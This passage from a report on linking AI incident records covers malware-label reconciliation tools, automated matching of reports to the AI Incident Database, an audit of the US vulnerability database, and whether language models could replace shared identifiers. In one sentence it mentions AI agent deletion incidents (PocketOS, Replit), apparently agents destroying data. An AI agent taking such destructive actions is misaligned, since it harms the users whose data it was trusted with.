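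The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it also benefits if agents seem dangerous. The researchers plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not working when they froze the data in September 2026.

### Reconciling malware names afterwards

Antivirus companies had not agreed on names for malware, so researchers wrote software to reconcile the different names. The best-known tool, AVclass, collects the labels that different products give a file and works out the most likely malware family. *AVCLASS* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a file that ten products had labelled.

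| Product | Label | What AVclass keeps |
|---|---|---|
| F-Prot | `W32/Solimba.B!Eldorado` | firseria |
| Avira | `PUA/Firseria.Gen` | firseria |
| Avast | `Win32:Solimba-D [PUP]` | firseria |
| Kaspersky | `not-virus:MSIL.Firseria.c` | firseria |
| BitDefender | `Gen:Adware.Solimba.1` | firseria |
| Emsisoft | `Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 (B)` | Nothing, because it copies BitDefender |
| VIPRE | `Outbrowse (fs)` | outbrowse |
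| AVG | `Outbrowse.Q` | outbrowse |
| K7GW | `Unwanted-Program (0049365d1)` | Nothing, because no other label contains the code |
| Agnitum | `Trojan.Adware!VIApHWnNQWk` | Nothing, because the words are generic |

The software first removes copied labels and splits the rest into words. It then drops generic words such as "trojan" and replaces known aliases, so "Solimba" becomes "Firseria". "Firseria" wins by five votes to two.

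AVclass finds aliases by calculating the share of files labelled with one name that also have the other. If the share is above 94% and the two names appear together on more than 20 files, it treats the first name as an alias of the second. Sebastián and colleagues ran the tool on 8.9 million files in ten datasets.

They measured AVclass's accuracy on five datasets whose malware families were already known. They used the F1 score, which combines a measure that falls when the tool groups different families together with one that falls when it splits a family up. AVclass scored between 62.3 and 93.9 out of 100. The highest score probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because the creators of that dataset had used antivirus labels to decide the families.

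The lowest score was largely due to one missed alias. AVclass did not identify "smartfortress" as a probable alias of "winwebsec", the family that 59% of the files in that dataset belonged to. Adding the alias by hand raised the score by 18 points. In the largest collection, AVclass found no family name for 19.2% of the files.

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy 8 and 12 percentage points higher than the previous leading tool on two test datasets, and about 40 million files labelled. The tool learns which products tend to be wrong about which families, and counts related products as one vote. It treats differently spelled names as aliases only if each usually appears alongside the other, because if nearly every file labelled A is also labelled B, but most files labelled B are not labelled A, then A may be only a part of B.

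Joyce and colleagues had to write 934 rules by hand to interpret the labels of 103 products, and companies can change their labels at any time. Tools that interpret these labels also have to choose a single grouping when companies' groupings conflict, as Maggi and colleagues found they often do.

AVclass and its successors also rely on file hashes to collect different companies' labels for the same file. AI incidents have no hashes, so a researcher first has to establish that different reports are about the same event.

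### Linking reports to AI incidents automatically

Software can help with that step too. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could match new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database, a task editors do by hand. The test used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

Their program turns the title and description of each report and incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how similar their lists are to the report's. The researchers trained the best model on three quarters of the data and tested it on 475 other reports. It placed the right incident in the top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a traditional method based on shared words. The model's success rate fell to 77.2% when it used only titles.

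Russo and colleagues do not report how often the right incident came first, but another of their measures allows an estimate. A report scores 1 point if the right incident comes first, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third. The average was 0.963, which implies that the right incident came first about 94 or 95% of the time. At that rate, a program that linked reports without human review would link five or six in every hundred to the wrong incident.

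The real task is also harder than the test. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program was never tested on a new one. If it received the first report of the PocketOS deletion, it would probably rank the similar Replit deletion near the top, and an editor would have to notice that they were different events. The editors may also have written some incident descriptions after reading the reports used in the test, which would make matching easier.

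The program would still save editors time, because choosing from a short list is much easier than searching hundreds of incidents. Russo and colleagues have not yet tested it in the editors' daily work.

### An audit of the US vulnerability database

Shared identifiers do not prevent errors in the rest of a record. In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) audited the National Vulnerability Database, in which every entry has a CVE number. They corrected a May 2018 copy with about 107,200 entries and compared research results before and after the corrections.

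Dates made the most difference. The database gives the date staff added an entry, which can be long after the vulnerability became public. The entry for one flaw in the blogging software WordPress was dated 14 March 2011 but linked to a public warning from 7 February. Anwar and colleagues collected dates from such links and used the earliest to estimate when each flaw became public.

In the original data, four of the ten busiest days for new vulnerabilities were New Year's Eves, probably because staff entered the last day of the year when they knew only the year. On 31 December 2004 there were 1,098 entries, nearly 45% of that year's total. The corrected data show only about 175 disclosures that day, and none of the ten busiest days is a New Year's Eve. Most are Mondays and Tuesdays. A researcher using the original dates might have concluded that companies were disclosing vulnerabilities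 during the holidays to avoid attention.

Company names were inconsistent too. About 10% of the 18,991 were variants that the researchers could combine, such as "bea" and "bea_systems". Combining them hardly affected the ranking of companies by number of vulnerabilities. Oracle gained more than 100, but the order of the top ten stayed the same. The variants were more of a problem for anyone looking up a single company, since a search for "bea" would have found 171 entries and missed 14.

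The audit also changed which type of flaw appeared to be most often critical. Only about a third of the entries had a rating on the newest severity scale, and among those it was buffer overflows. When Anwar and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the missing ratings, it became SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. This result is less certain than the one about dates, because the model put only 86% of flaws in the right severity category.

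CVE numbers did not prevent any of these problems, but they made the corrections easier to share. Anyone with the researchers' list of better dates can match it to their own copy of the database by CVE number.

### What an identifier cannot fix

| Problem | What a shared identifier does |
|---|---|
| Two databases record the same event | Lets a program link the records |
| A paper cites an event under an unfamiliar title | Lets readers find the right record |
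| Two databases disagree about the cause | Shows that they disagree about the same event, but not which is right |
| Nobody reported the event | Nothing |
| Nobody knows how many people used the system | Nothing |

CVE lets anyone count published vulnerabilities without matching reports from different companies. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,223 new CVE records in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. AI tools that find flaws account for much of this growth, so it does not mean that software became almost six times as dangerous. The dates show when somebody published a flaw, not when they found it. After the Linux project became a CVE Numbering Authority in 2024, it began numbering thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for that year and the next. As Epoch AI points out, the records also leave out flaws that someone has found but not yet disclosed.

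Reports of AI incidents have more gaps. An incident gets into a public database only if somebody notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells someone who publishes it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, which the services' operators might otherwise never have known about.

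Usage figures are usually missing too. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that US chatbots gave harmful responses in about 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimated number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough, partly because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Even a perfect list of incidents would have shown only the rise in harmful responses and not the fall in their share, because it would not have included the total number of conversations.

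People in aviation voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Kumar and colleagues, its staff combine several reports of one event into a single incident. Even with these duplicates merged, they warn that the reports cannot show how often a problem happens or establish a reliable trend. If pilots became twice as willing to report near collisions, the number of reports would double even if flying was just as safe as before.

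Voluntary reports are still useful for learning what can go wrong. One well-documented near collision can reveal a confusing procedure, even if many others went unreported. Kumar and colleagues similarly use their registry to find failures that tests don't cover.

### Whether language models make a common scheme unnecessary

If a language model can tell whether two reports describe the same event, organisations may not need to agree on identifiers. This approach would require no committee, no funding for a registry and no cooperation from AI companies. A model can also go through years of old reports that nobody will ever number by hand. It can apply different rules for different studies, counting the 20 visa applications as one incident for one researcher and as 20 for another.

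Language models are likely to keep improving at this, so their present error rates are a weak objection. A more lasting problem is that some reports lack the necessary facts. Hugging Face's first disclosure of its breach, for example, could not name OpenAI. A model might have guessed the connection by comparing the disclosure with a confidential report from OpenAI, but it would not have had access to that report. A shared number would have let outsiders link the two reports without seeing confidential details.

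Small error rates also matter when there are many possible pairs. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Comparing every incident in one with every incident in the other would take about 13.5 million comparisons. A model that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 would produce about 135 false matches, while the databases can share at most 1,460 incidents. Researchers can reduce false matches by comparing only incidents with similar dates or companies, but they will then miss some true matches.

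Different researchers may also use different models and get different totals from the same reports. To check or reuse someone's matches, others need a record of which reports the model matched. The simplest way to keep that record is to give matching reports the same identifier.

People who handle large numbers of reports seem to favour using models alongside identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that participants thought AI could help sort reports and write records at scale, but people still needed to verify the results. Participants also listed identifiers among the parts of CVE's data and processes that needed improvement. For AI incidents, a model could suggest likely matches, an editor could check the doubtful ones, and the database could store the decision under a permanent number. The model would do most of the reading, and later researchers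 would not have to repeat that work.
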